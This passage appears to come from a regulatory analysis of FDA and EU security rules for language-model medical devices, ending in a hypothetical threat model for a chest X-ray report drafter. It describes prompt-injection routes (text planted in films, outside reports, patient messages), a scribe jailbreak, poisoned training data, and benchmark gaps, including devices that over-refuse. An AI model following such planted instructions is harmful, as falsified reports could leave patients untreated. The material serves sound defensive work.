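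FDA issued the guidance on 3 February 2026 to replace a version from June 2025, using a procedure for minor changes and technical clarifications (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*, 2026). The revision mainly updated references to FDA's quality rules, which now incorporate the international standard ISO 13485 (Al-Faruque, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, 2026). Most of the security advice therefore probably dates from June 2025 or earlier, before Lee and colleagues published their medical-advice experiment and before Mindgard tested Heidi and Doctronic.

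FDA encourages manufacturers to adopt a secure product development framework, a set of processes for reducing the number and severity of vulnerabilities in a product from design to retirement. Companies can use an existing framework or their own. The framework is meant to build security in early, because adding it to a finished device often requires a redesign.

### Threat models and exploitability

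A threat model is a structured account of who could attack a system, by what route and with what effect. FDA wants it to cover the whole system, including suppliers, updates and connected devices, and to state its assumptions. For example, FDA recommends that manufacturers assume an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or resend messages. The maker of the X-ray drafter therefore couldn't treat an image as safe just because it came from the hospital's own archive. But this assumption doesn't cover a referral letter that already contained a planted command when it reached the network, so the threat model also has to include who writes the text.

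Each threat then needs a risk rating. In ordinary safety work, engineers consider how severe and how probable a harm would be. FDA thinks this doesn't work for cybersecurity, because neither past incidents nor modelling can give a reliable probability of attack. Instead of probability, it uses exploitability, meaning how feasible or easy it is to exploit a vulnerability, and by what technical means. FDA also recommends a separate safety assessment, with a clear method for passing security risks into it.

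A manufacturer therefore can't rate prompt injection as low risk merely because nobody has reported an attack on a real patient's record. An attack success rate is better evidence because it measures how often attempted attacks succeed, though not how often people will attempt them.

Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case and design controls for it, or justify a milder rating over the product's whole life. The milder rating may be hard to justify for a language model. FDA warns that if a penetration tester (someone hired to attack a product) can exploit a weakness, attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the device ages. If a device keeps the same model for five years, attackers have that long to improve the wording of their attacks.

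FDA also wants companies to reconsider minor bugs with attackers in mind. A fault that appears occasionally in normal use may be acceptable, but an attacker who learns how to trigger it could make it happen continuously.

### Architecture views, controls and tests

FDA asks for diagrams with explanations, called architecture views, that let its reviewers follow data and commands through the system. It recommends at least four types.

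| View | What it covers | Example for a language-model device (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Global system | The device and all its connections | The hosted model and the document library it searches |
| Multi-patient harm | Attacks that could hurt many people | A false guideline retrieved for every patient with the same condition |
| Updateability and patchability | The full path of an update to the device | The arrangements for moving to a new model |
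| Security use cases | Functions where a security failure could affect safety or effectiveness | Drafting a report from an image and old notes |

FDA's recommended controls include authentication, encryption and event logging. Many protect data from tampering on its way to the device. A digital signature, for example, can show that a scan hasn't changed since the scanner produced it. But FDA acknowledges that these methods don't check whether the data is valid. A properly signed referral letter could still contain a hidden command, and a signed record could contain a false allergy.

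FDA also recommends checking that outside data has the expected format and falls within safe limits. A range check can reject an impossible blood sugar reading, but an instruction planted in a clinical note would pass a format check because notes are free text. Least privilege, which FDA also recommends, is more useful against planted instructions because it doesn't depend on detecting them.

The recommended tests have a similar gap. FDA lists fuzz testing, in which a program sends malformed or unexpected data to the software to see whether it fails. This can find a corrupted DICOM file that crashes the drafter, but random data is unlikely to produce a persuasive false guideline. FDA also lists "abuse or misuse cases" and penetration testing, both of which could include planted instructions. It doesn't say that they must, so a manufacturer could submit a long penetration test report without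 having tested for injection.

For penetration tests, FDA asks manufacturers to report how independent and expert the testers were, what they tested, how long they spent and what they found. It also asks for any outside tester's original report, not just the manufacturer's summary. It recommends repeating security tests after release at intervals that suit the risk, such as once a year. If the supplier changes the model every few months, an annual test would leave most versions untested.

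### Labelling and risks passed to users

Labelling includes manuals and other information for users. FDA suggests that it cover the SBOM, network connections, security settings, logs and the date support ends. A manufacturer can pass some risks to users if it explains the risks and the users can manage them. FDA recommends that manufacturers consider including these risk-management tasks in usability testing.

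This recommendation matters for any manufacturer that relies on a radiologist to notice hidden text. The manual might tell the radiologist to inspect each image for it, but the oncology and surgical-video studies give no evidence that this would work. A manufacturer could test this by mixing altered and unaltered images in a normal working list.

### Controlled and uncontrolled risk

After assessing a vulnerability and its safeguards, a company has to judge the remaining risk of patient harm. FDA calls this risk controlled if it is acceptably low, and uncontrolled if it is unacceptable because the mitigations and compensating controls are inadequate. Compensating controls are safeguards outside the device's design that users apply in the field, such as a hospital rule that blocks outside documents from reaching the drafter.

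The same weakness in a model can create either a controlled or an uncontrolled risk. In the insulin example, the risk from the command to set the dose to 60 units was controlled because the model couldn't set doses. The risk from recording 62 as 162 would probably be uncontrolled without a meter reading or another independent check. FDA hasn't published a decision on a case like this, so both classifications are inferences from its definitions.

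The classification determines how quickly the manufacturer must act. A critical vulnerability that could cause uncontrolled risk needs an update as soon as possible. "Known unacceptable vulnerabilities" need updates on a regular cycle, and FDA reads this category as also covering vulnerabilities with controlled risk. The wording is confusing because a controlled risk is by definition acceptable, but under FDA's reading a manufacturer can't stop updating a product just because its known vulnerabilities are currently under control.

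FDA sets no fixed length for the cycle. It expects the length to depend on the device and its surroundings, and contrasts a connected thermometer with a surgical robot. It adds that a seemingly harmless device may still give an attacker a way into more dangerous ones.

### Whether susceptibility to injection is a vulnerability

Congress did not define "vulnerability" in section 524B. FDA defines it broadly, as a weakness that someone could exploit in an information system, its security procedures, internal controls or implementation, or in human behaviour. The weakness need not be specific to one product or have a patch. A language model that follows instructions in a referral letter seems to meet this definition. This is an inference, but FDA's wording makes the opposite reading hard to defend.

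A manufacturer would probably make matters worse by replying, as Heidi Health's head of security did, that this is a known property of language models. A well-known weakness is harder to leave out of the file than an obscure one, because FDA treats exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure. FDA also wants companies to consider further controls for any known weakness that the design only partly mitigates.

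The case for treating an injected command as a cybersecurity threat is weaker when the person who wrote it had permission to write the text, but FDA's definitions may still cover it. FDA defines a threat partly in terms of unauthorised access, disclosure or modification of information, and a patient who types a command into her own message hasn't broken into anything. However, the command may still change a report in a way that nobody authorised, and FDA's definition of cybersecurity includes preventing misuse. FDA also states that threats need not be attacks and that security failures can be unintentional, so even a pen mark on the wrong slide might count.

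A false allergy is harder to classify. If a patient mistakenly reports one to a nurse and the software repeats it, the software is using the record as its designers intended, so that risk seems to fit better in the ordinary safety assessment. If an intruder changed the allergy list, the break-in would clearly be a security problem, even though the software would give the same answer.

The lack of a patch doesn't excuse the manufacturer either. Section 524B requires updates to "address" vulnerabilities, not necessarily eliminate them, and FDA accepts that no device can be completely secure. The agency regards an update as a change to the device's code that addresses a cyber risk. A company that can't stop its model from following planted commands can still change the code around the model. For example, it could stop sending image comments to the drafter or have ordinary software display the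 insulin dose. By inference, both changes would count as updates, but waiting for the model's supplier to solve prompt injection would not.

Companies also have to decide how to count prompt injection vulnerabilities. Counting every successful wording separately would make the list endless, while a single entry for susceptibility would stay open for the product's whole life and show little about progress. Either method would distort the figures that FDA recommends tracking, such as the percentage of vulnerabilities patched and the time each patch takes. A workable compromise would be to record susceptibility once as a permanent weakness, then list each route by which it could harm a patient, so the company could close or restrict those routes one at a time. FDA doesn't prescribe this or any other counting method for injection.

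### Model weights and hosted models in an SBOM

Section 524B requires a software bill of materials (SBOM) covering software components, but it doesn't define "software" or mention AI models. FDA describes an SBOM as a formal inventory of components and dependencies, including the other software each component needs to work. Neither the statute nor FDA's description states whether a file of model weights belongs in an SBOM.

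The best textual argument for including weights in an SBOM comes from a footnote. To explain which devices contain software, FDA cites a definition from the standards institute NIST that includes both programs and "data stored in hardware". Weights are data, and the model can't produce an answer without them. But FDA used that definition to decide whether programmable chips contain software, so it may not have meant SBOMs to list every data file. The program that runs the weights is plainly software and belongs in the SBOM either way.

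If the manufacturer downloads a model and installs it in the device, listing the exact version in the SBOM is sensible whichever reading is correct. Suppose a researcher discovers that poisoned training data gave one release of a public model hidden behaviour. A manufacturer that had recorded only "language model" couldn't easily tell which of its products contained that release. The SBOM entry would not reveal the poisoning, so the manufacturer would still need to test the model and question the supplier.

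A hosted model is a harder case because its weights never enter the hospital or the manufacturer's own servers. The stronger argument seems to be that it is a component of the device, because FDA wants an SBOM to include dependencies and the drafter depends on the model for every report. But the text doesn't settle the question, and one could argue that the model is an outside service, like an electricity supply, rather than a component.

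The manufacturer may not know enough about a supplier's model to complete the SBOM entry. FDA lets manufacturers explain why they can't provide particular information. A company could list the supplier, model name, version and end-of-support date, then explain what the supplier refused to disclose.

A hosted model left out of the SBOM should still appear in the submission, because FDA recommends showing all cloud connections in the global system view and considering suppliers in the threat model. Listing the model in the SBOM therefore matters less for informing FDA than for helping hospitals and the manufacturer trace it later.

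### When the supplier changes the model

A supplier can replace a hosted model without changing the device maker's code. The drafter would look the same to the radiologist but might respond differently to planted text.

Whether replacing a model on the supplier's server counts as an update depends on which of FDA's definitions is used. For the patching duties, an update is an action that modifies device code to address a cyber risk, so replacing the model wouldn't qualify unless the hosted model counts as device code. FDA's glossary definition is broader: a modification to a medical device's software to correct, prevent, adapt or improve something. That definition doesn't depend on who makes the change. The guidance doesn't resolve this difference for hosted models.

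The manufacturer is responsible under either reading, because Congress placed the duties on the company that applied to FDA. If a supplier's change made the drafter follow more planted commands, the manufacturer would have to address the resulting risk. Its contract with the supplier might let it recover money but wouldn't transfer its duties under section 524B. This is also an inference, though it follows closely from the statute.

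FDA's advice on modifications fits language models poorly. When a change requires a new submission, the amount of security information needed depends partly on whether the change may affect cybersecurity. FDA lists new connections and different encryption as changes that may affect it, and a new algorithm with the same architecture, software structure and connectivity as one that probably won't. Replacing one language model with another could fit that last description, yet the new model could be much easier to attack, as the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

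The examples are general, and FDA reserves the right to consider any known security concern when it reviews a change. A manufacturer would be safer treating a new language model as a change that may affect cybersecurity and repeating its injection tests. Separate FDA guidance covers when a software change needs a new submission.

Manufacturers can avoid unexpected model changes by paying for a fixed version or by running a downloadable model themselves. Both options fit FDA's advice to control suppliers, authenticate updates and plan for when a component loses support. But a fixed version keeps its weaknesses while newer models improve, and a supplier may eventually withdraw it. The manufacturer needs time to test a replacement before that happens, so the notice period in the supplier's contract could matter as much as any technical safeguard.

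In a discussion paper of August 2026, FDA noted that a generative device may evolve through changes to its model, prompts, retrieval methods or guardrails, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The paper creates no new duties. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA plans to draft advice on generative AI and finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices in the 2027 fiscal year. Until then, a manufacturer can ask FDA about a hosted model before applying, through a Q-submission, which the agency recommends for discussing cybersecurity early in a device's design.

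## Rules and proposals that name attacks on AI

FDA's cybersecurity guidance for connected devices does not mention prompt injection or model weights. The agency has named attacks on AI in two other documents, neither of which binds manufacturers. European Union law lists such attacks but does not use the term "prompt injection".

| Text | Status | Attacks named | Names prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
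| FDA draft guidance, January 2025 | Draft for comment | Data poisoning, model theft, evasion, data leakage and others | No |
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Request for feedback | Adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation | Yes, in a proposed benchmark |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Law, with the relevant duties postponed | Data and model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality | No |

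### The draft guidance of January 2025

According to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the draft guidance covers device software with at least one "AI model", which FDA defines as a mathematical construct that makes predictions from new data. A language model predicts the next token, so the chest X-ray drafter would qualify.

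The cybersecurity section of FDA's draft guidance lists seven risks that makers of cyber devices should address, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. The examples in the table are inferences and do not come from FDA.

| Risk | Possible example in the drafter |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone alters the training films so that the model calls any film with a certain mark normal |
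| Model inversion and stealing | An attacker queries the model until he can reconstruct training data or build a copy |
| Model evasion | An attacker alters a film so that the model misses a collapsed lung |
| Data leakage | A draft reveals another patient's details |
| Overfitting | An attacker exploits a model that learned its training films too closely and handles unfamiliar ones badly |
| Model bias | Manipulated training data makes the model miss more disease in one group of patients |
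| Performance drift | An attacker gradually changes the incoming images, and accuracy declines |

Overfitting, bias and drift usually arise without an attack. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company that advises device makers, recommends tracking drift and bias through ordinary performance monitoring and, where relevant, investigating whether an attack caused them.

Prompt injection isn't on the list. Another guide from Blue Goat Cyber includes it among the threats that an AI submission is "now expected to address", but the law firm Hogan Lovells gives the same seven risks as Faegre Drinker in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, so Blue Goat Cyber probably added it. Its advice is sensible, but a manufacturer shouldn't cite it as FDA's position.

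The omission may not matter much, because the seven risks are only examples. The National Law Review also describes model evasion as crafting inputs to deceive a model, which would cover a referral letter with a hidden command. But a manufacturer could read "evasion" more narrowly, as computed changes to pixels, and test only those. In Shiroshima and Takemoto's experiment, planted instructions fooled Claude 4 Sonnet far more often than pixel changes did, so testing only pixel changes would have missed most of that model's weakness.

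FDA would want a submission to describe the model and its data and give evidence on validation, risk management, cybersecurity and monitoring. Faegre Drinker notes that the six pages on validation cover how the combined performance of the person and the device should affect a study's design. That would suit a test of whether radiologists catch hidden text, because such a test scores the radiologist and the drafter together. For the threat model, Hogan Lovells points to AAMI CR515:2025, which gives detailed advice for medical devices that use machine learning.

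In October 2026 the draft was still out for comment and "not for implementation", according to Blue Goat Cyber's guide. FDA plans to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year. The draft is also becoming outdated. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* describes it as a supplement to FDA's general cybersecurity guidance of 2023, which the agency has since replaced twice.

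### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. FDA says on the web page for its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence FDA will expect in future applications. A news roundup from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, mistakenly called the paper draft guidance on the day it appeared, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

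Rick Abramson, who directs FDA's digital health centre, has said the aim is "formal policy guidance" (Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). That could take months or years. FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later (Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).

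Lawyers and regulatory experts also disagree about whether FDA already has the power to do what it describes. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) argues that the approach would almost certainly require changes to the statute. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the ideas for reviewing a device before sale fit existing processes and only the later controls may need new powers. Testing for prompt injection before sale seems least likely to need a new law, since FDA already recommends penetration tests.

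In the paper, FDA counts a device as generative if generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality", according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This definition bears on the dispute over UpDoc, the insulin app. UpDoc's dosing software doesn't need a language model, but the conversation with the patient is a large part of how the product works, and a natural reading of "functionality" would include it. Someone could still argue that the model isn't integral because patients can enter everything in a form.

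#### Risk by independence and consequence

FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function by how independently the software acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. In examples from the paper that Innolitics reports, suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only gives information in both cases.

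Neither axis measures how easily an outsider can reach the model. Suppose one model drafts X-ray reports from the image alone, and another also reads notes and letters from other hospitals. Both would have the same position on the grid, because both write drafts for a radiologist and a missed collapsed lung is equally serious in either, but many more attackers could reach the second.

Lenz compares the axes with ISO 14971, the standard for managing risk in medical devices, which bases risk on the probability and severity of harm. She reasons that more independence means less oversight, which makes a wrong output more likely to do harm. This reasoning is sound for ordinary errors, but for attacks, FDA's cybersecurity guidance replaces probability with exploitability, which the grid doesn't include. A manufacturer could rate exploitability separately, but shouldn't use the grid alone to decide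 how much security testing a product gets.

#### Benchmark element S.2

FDA might assess a generative device before sale roughly as medicine assesses a doctor. The manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and then confirm the results in more realistic clinical conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks could cover, including clinical knowledge, dose calculation, consistency over repeated runs, and an AI agent's ability to pause for human approval before an irreversible step.

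Prompt injection comes under element S.2, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". Innolitics says this element would test whether adversarial prompts, injected instructions, emotional manipulation or a long conversation could move the device outside its intended role. A device that refuses too many proper requests would also fail.

The penalty for refusing too much addresses a gap in tests like Mount Sinai's test of unsafe instructions, where a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. A pathology program could avoid being misled by pen marks by refusing every slide with readable writing, but it would have rejected about one slide in eight at the five German institutes. FDA would need to report refusals separately from successful attacks, because averaging the two could give a device that is useless because it refuses too much the same score as a vulnerable one.

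The word "scope" is a bigger problem. Mindgard's jailbreak of Heidi clearly took the scribe outside its role, since its instructions forbade it to diagnose. But a planted command to report no collapsed lung leaves the X-ray drafter within its role of writing chest X-ray reports. An insulin app that records a blood sugar of 62 as 162 is also still doing its job. If the people who write the S.2 tests look mainly for answers on forbidden subjects, a device could pass while writing false reports on command. They could avoid this by also checking whether planted text changed an otherwise correct answer.

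One of FDA's principles would require the manufacturer to test the finished product as patients or doctors will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone". The tests would then include the product's cropping, system prompts and filters, which would make them much more informative than most of the published experiments.

### A benchmark score against a determined attacker

Lenz describes a benchmark as a reusable set of tests that measures performance at one point in time. The result is usually an average. If the device fails test *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, its average failure rate over *n* tests is

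(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

A security assessor cares more about the largest *p*ᵢ that an attacker could find, including in cases that nobody put in the benchmark.

Suppose two drafters each fail 2 percent of 1,000 injection tests. The first has a 2 percent chance of failing any given test, while the second always fails the same 20 and passes the other 980. An attacker who practises on his own copy of either product, choosing tests at random, would need about 50 tries on average to get his first success. If he then uses the same doctored film at the hospital, it has only a 2 percent chance of working against the first drafter but will work every time against the second.

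The second drafter is more dangerous to sell but easier to fix, because its developer can see which 20 tests it failed. GPT-5.6 Sol's results over repeated attempts suggest that real models have some of this unevenness.

An average can also improve while the most harmful attacks succeed almost as often as before. Kearns's redesign of his hospital software stopped many of the commands in free-text fields but hardly any of those that changed the diagnosis. A benchmark that reported only the total would have made the redesigned software look much safer.

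FDA's comparison with doctors weakens here. The agency notes that examiners don't test clinicians on every situation they may meet, but combine structured assessments of their knowledge and reasoning. This works fairly well because patients don't usually choose their symptoms to exploit gaps in a doctor's training. Doctors also differ, so a trick that fools one may fail on the next. But every hospital that uses the same version of a drafter has the same weaknesses.

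Publishing the tests would create another difficulty. Innolitics reports that FDA recognises contamination as a problem with public benchmarks, because a model may have seen the questions in training. A model trained on published injection tests might learn to resist old attacks but be no better at resisting new wording, which Ye and colleagues suspect has already happened. FDA asks whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). These organisations could keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, but they would still be testing known kinds of attack.

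S.2 could still be useful. A shared benchmark would let FDA compare products, and a manufacturer could repeat it cheaply whenever the model changed. It could also apply to generative devices that don't meet the definition of a cyber device. It would be a mistake only if a manufacturer treated a passing score as a replacement for penetration testing. With a pass mark of 95 percent, for example, a device could pass while failing 5 percent of the tests, whereas a security assessor would check whether any of those failures could kill someone.

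The next stage, which FDA calls clinical confirmation, probably wouldn't reveal the difference. It could include tests on past patients' data, or a "shadow deployment" in which the device works on live cases but doctors don't see its answers. Both are good ways to find ordinary mistakes, but deliberate attacks are probably rare in that data, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the device resists them. FDA also suggests using actors as standardised patients, and an actor could easily try to manipulate the chatbot.

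### Monitoring after sale

FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could predict. Its point about versions is a good one. Lenz doubts that FDA will accept much more uncertainty, because in her experience it has been reluctant to make this trade even though earlier guidance allows it.

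The case for the trade is weaker for attacks than for gradual decline. If clinicians review a random 1 percent of the drafter's reports, they will eventually notice a general fall in accuracy, but there is a 99 percent chance that nobody reviews a single report changed by an attacker. Monitoring would help more if software selected suspicious reports for review, such as those that contradict an earlier film.

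Repeating the benchmark is more promising. In 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a cloud supplier's model. If the nightly test included injection attempts, the manufacturer could also learn within a day that a new version was easier to attack. FDA now asks the industry how manufacturers should detect such changes.

Another proposal would let a model's developer give FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to in their applications. Innolitics says this information could include guardrails, known failures in health care and commitments to announce updates. This could help device makers whose suppliers disclose little about a hosted model. But the scheme would be voluntary, and FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". It would be most useful for security if it included the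 results of prompt injection tests for each version of the model.

### The comments FDA received

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to testing for general "competency". The Chamber, a business lobby, wants tests of the specific tasks a device performs, which identify where it works reliably and where it doesn't. Its argument is about evaluation in general, not security, but would suit security well, because a list of the situations in which a device fails is much more useful to a hospital than a single score for staying within scope.

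The Chamber also wants FDA to take into account any human who reviews the output before a clinical decision, and that person's qualifications. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, which a radiologist can often see on the film, but less convincing for hidden instructions, which may be invisible even to a highly qualified one.

Public discussion of the paper has focused more on evidence and cost than on attackers. Covington and Arnold & Porter do not mention prompt injection in their summaries, and neither does Lenz. Innolitics mentions it, but advises companies that answer only one of FDA's 26 questions to choose the one about monitoring after sale.

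### The EU AI Act and medical device rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the only one of the three texts with legal force. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the maker must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

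A hidden command in a referral letter seems to fit the last phrase, although the Act labels such inputs "adversarial examples or model evasion". The reference to unauthorised third parties fits less well when a patient writes the command in her own message, or a doctor jailbreaks a scribe he is allowed to use. A pen mark on the wrong slide falls outside the last phrase because nobody designed it to mislead the model. Article 15(4), which covers errors and inconsistencies in a system's surroundings, fits that case better.

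As passed, the Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, has to examine it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this examination, so the X-ray drafter would be high-risk. The duties were due to apply to such products in August 2027, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as software that screens job applicants.

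In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different list in the AI Act, for products regulated mainly under their own sector's laws. Article 15(5) doesn't directly bind the makers of products on that list, so anyone preparing a device for 2028 needs to check which list it is on before deciding whether the article directly applies.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, whatever happens to the AI Act. It doesn't name any attack on AI, but it requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the security measures needed to run it, including protection against unauthorised access. That protection would not stop a prompt injection in a letter that a hospital accepted in the normal way, though manufacturers must also manage the device's risks in general, including the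 risk of a false report caused by such a letter.

The main EU advice on these duties is MDCG 2019-16, a cybersecurity guide that the member states' medical device experts published in 2019 and revised in 2020. Researchers only began to use the term "prompt injection" in 2022, so manufacturers have to work out for themselves how the guide's general advice on security risks applies to language models. The guide also recognises that security measures can harm patients. One example would be a drafter that refused to process an urgent film because a technologist had written on it.

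## A worked security file for a chest X-ray report drafter

The chest X-ray drafter is hypothetical, but companies are developing products like it. In March 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, a vision-language model that drafts preliminary findings for a radiologist. In June Aidoc announced the same designation for First Read, which drafts report text from chest X-rays. Mondaq points out that the designation isn't clearance.

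The security file below is invented. Every product detail, rating, date, time limit and test size in it is illustrative unless it comes from a named source.

In this version of the drafter, another company hosts the vision-language model, and some of the earlier reports the model reads come from other hospitals.

### The documents behind the file

The file follows ANSI/AAMI SW96:2023, a security standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). According to ANSI, the US standards institute, the standard requires a manufacturer to analyse, evaluate and control security risks, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, write a report, and keep looking for new risks after the product goes on sale. The standard works alongside ISO 14971, which covers safety risks in general.

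SW96 sets out what to do, but newcomers may need more help with how to do it. Todd (2024), a systems engineer with 29 years in medical products, offers example tables and rating scales. The drafter's file uses his scales, which are not part of the standard.

AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), usually called CR515, is a 26-page supplement to SW96. It covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or that affect it differently, according to ANSI's *AAMI CR515:2025*, so a manufacturer that used it alone could overlook an ordinary threat such as a stolen password. AAMI (2026) says it chose a short consensus report over a full standard because the threats were developing quickly. FDA's recognition of CR515 took effect on 19 February 2026, according to Arnett.

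CR515 lists 15 types of threat. In Hogan Lovells' outline, planted text seems to fit "adversarial evasion", and an unexpected change to a hosted model seems to fit "AI supply chain attacks". The firm has also noticed a dramatic increase in FDA's security questions about AI devices, including devices whose only connection is a USB port.

### Data flow and trust boundaries

The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), from the research organisation MITRE and the medical device consortium MDIC, organises threat modelling around four questions: what the team is building, how that could fail, how the team will respond, and whether its analysis was thorough enough. FDA funded the playbook, but it isn't FDA guidance. It also predates the term "prompt injection", so the drafter's maker has to add that threat itself.

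To answer the first question, the team draws the data's path and marks the trust boundaries. These are the points where data passes from one party's control to another's, so the receiver has to check it.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who could have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Image archive to drafter | The film and the text fields in its file | The clinic that took the film, hospital staff or an intruder |
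| 2. Patient record to drafter | Earlier reports | Anyone who wrote, carried or forwarded them |
| 3. Drafter to hosted model | The developer's instructions, the film and the reports, in one prompt | The drafter's maker and everyone above |
| 4. Hosted model to drafter | The draft | The model's supplier and everyone above |
| 5. Radiologist to patient record | The signed report | The radiologist and everyone above |

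The flow is a loop, because the drafter will read the signed report the next time the patient has an X-ray. If a radiologist signs a draft containing a false statement, the drafter will later read that statement in one of the hospital's own reports. The file therefore treats all earlier reports as untrusted, wherever they came from.

Encryption at boundary 3 protects the prompt on its way to the supplier, but it doesn't remove any text already planted in the prompt. The drawing should also show that no boundary inside the model separates the developer's instructions from the words in a report.

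*SAM*, by Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues, provides a template for such drawings, based on descriptions of 20 cleared devices that use machine learning. The template has six parts: the patient, a sensor, an interface device, the model, a medical practitioner and an actuator, such as an insulin pump. The drafter has no actuator, so its maker would delete that part. Hallajiyan and colleagues assume that the model runs in a secure cloud. A manufacturer that copied this assumption would probably not consider what happens if the supplier changes the model.

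### Three threats

Todd recommends listing the product's assets, meaning the parts worth protecting, and checking each against six kinds of threat known by the initials STRIDE:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or removing the record of who did what
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining powers that one shouldn't have

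If the team decides that one of these can't affect an asset, it writes down why. For the draft report, it finds three threats that need the most attention:

- **Text in the pixels.** Someone adds writing to the film that makes the model omit a collapsed lung.
- **Text in an outside report.** An earlier report from another hospital contains words that have the same effect.
- **A changed hosted model.** The supplier replaces the model, and the new one follows planted text more readily or misses more disease.

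Adding text to the pixels of a finished film is plainly tampering, but text in an outside report may not be, since its author may have had permission to write the report. Elevation of privilege fits that case better, because someone permitted only to write a report ends up instructing the software. A team that looked for prompt injection only under tampering might miss injection through a report.

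System-theoretic process analysis starts from the harm and works backwards. Engineers developed it for safety, and its security version is called STPA-Sec. The table applies its five steps to the drafter.

| Step | Result for the drafter |
|---|---|
| Name the loss | A patient with a collapsed lung goes untreated |
| Name the hazard | The signed report omits the collapse |
| Identify the control action | The drafter gives the radiologist a draft |
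| Say when that action is unsafe | The film shows a collapse, the draft omits it, and the radiologist relies on the draft |
| Set a constraint | An earlier report must not remove a finding that the model made from the film alone |

The constraint is the most useful result because engineers can build it into the software. It also covers both false statements and commands, without anyone having to recognise either.

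### A tool for finding attack routes

Many medical developers lack the security expertise to decide when an action could become unsafe and how an attacker might cause it. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) automated much of this analysis in *SAMD*. Their tool finds the technologies mentioned in a device's documents and looks up the ten most recent entries for each in the public CVE catalogue of software flaws. A language model then selects the flaws that could let someone feed the device false data and describes a possible attack for each.

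The researchers tried the tool on five cleared devices, including d-Nav, the insulin calculator that UpDoc named as its predecessor. It selected 57 possible flaws, and they confirmed 36 of them, or 63 percent. One was in image-viewing software compatible with IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease, and might let an intruder alter the retinal images. The tool took about three minutes on IDx-DR, compared with an estimated five and a half hours by hand.

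The reported 95.3 percent accuracy of the attack descriptions should be read with more caution. Two other language models judged the descriptions, and the figure gives each device equal weight. IDx-DR accounted for 17 of the 36 descriptions and had the lowest score, 76.5 percent. Overall, the judges accepted 32 of the 36 descriptions, or 89 percent. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review.

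For the drafter, this tool might find a flaw in the image archive that would let an intruder write on films. It would be little help with text in an outside report, because the catalogue lists software flaws and such a report can reach a hospital without exploiting any. Because the tool is limited to ten recent entries, it could also miss an old flaw in an archive that the hospital hasn't updated for years.

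### Ratings before and after controls

Todd rates exploitability on five levels, from "very easy" (anyone could carry out the attack with little effort) to "near impossible" (the attack needs special knowledge or highly restricted access). He assumes that someone will attack, so the team can't lower a rating on the grounds that attackers seem to lack a motive.

Todd rates severity from S1 to S5 and recommends using the same scale as the safety assessment. In the drafter's file, S4 means life-threatening harm to one patient and S5 to several. The ratings below are illustrative, but the risk level for each pair of ratings comes from Todd's example matrix.

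| Threat | Before controls | Main controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|
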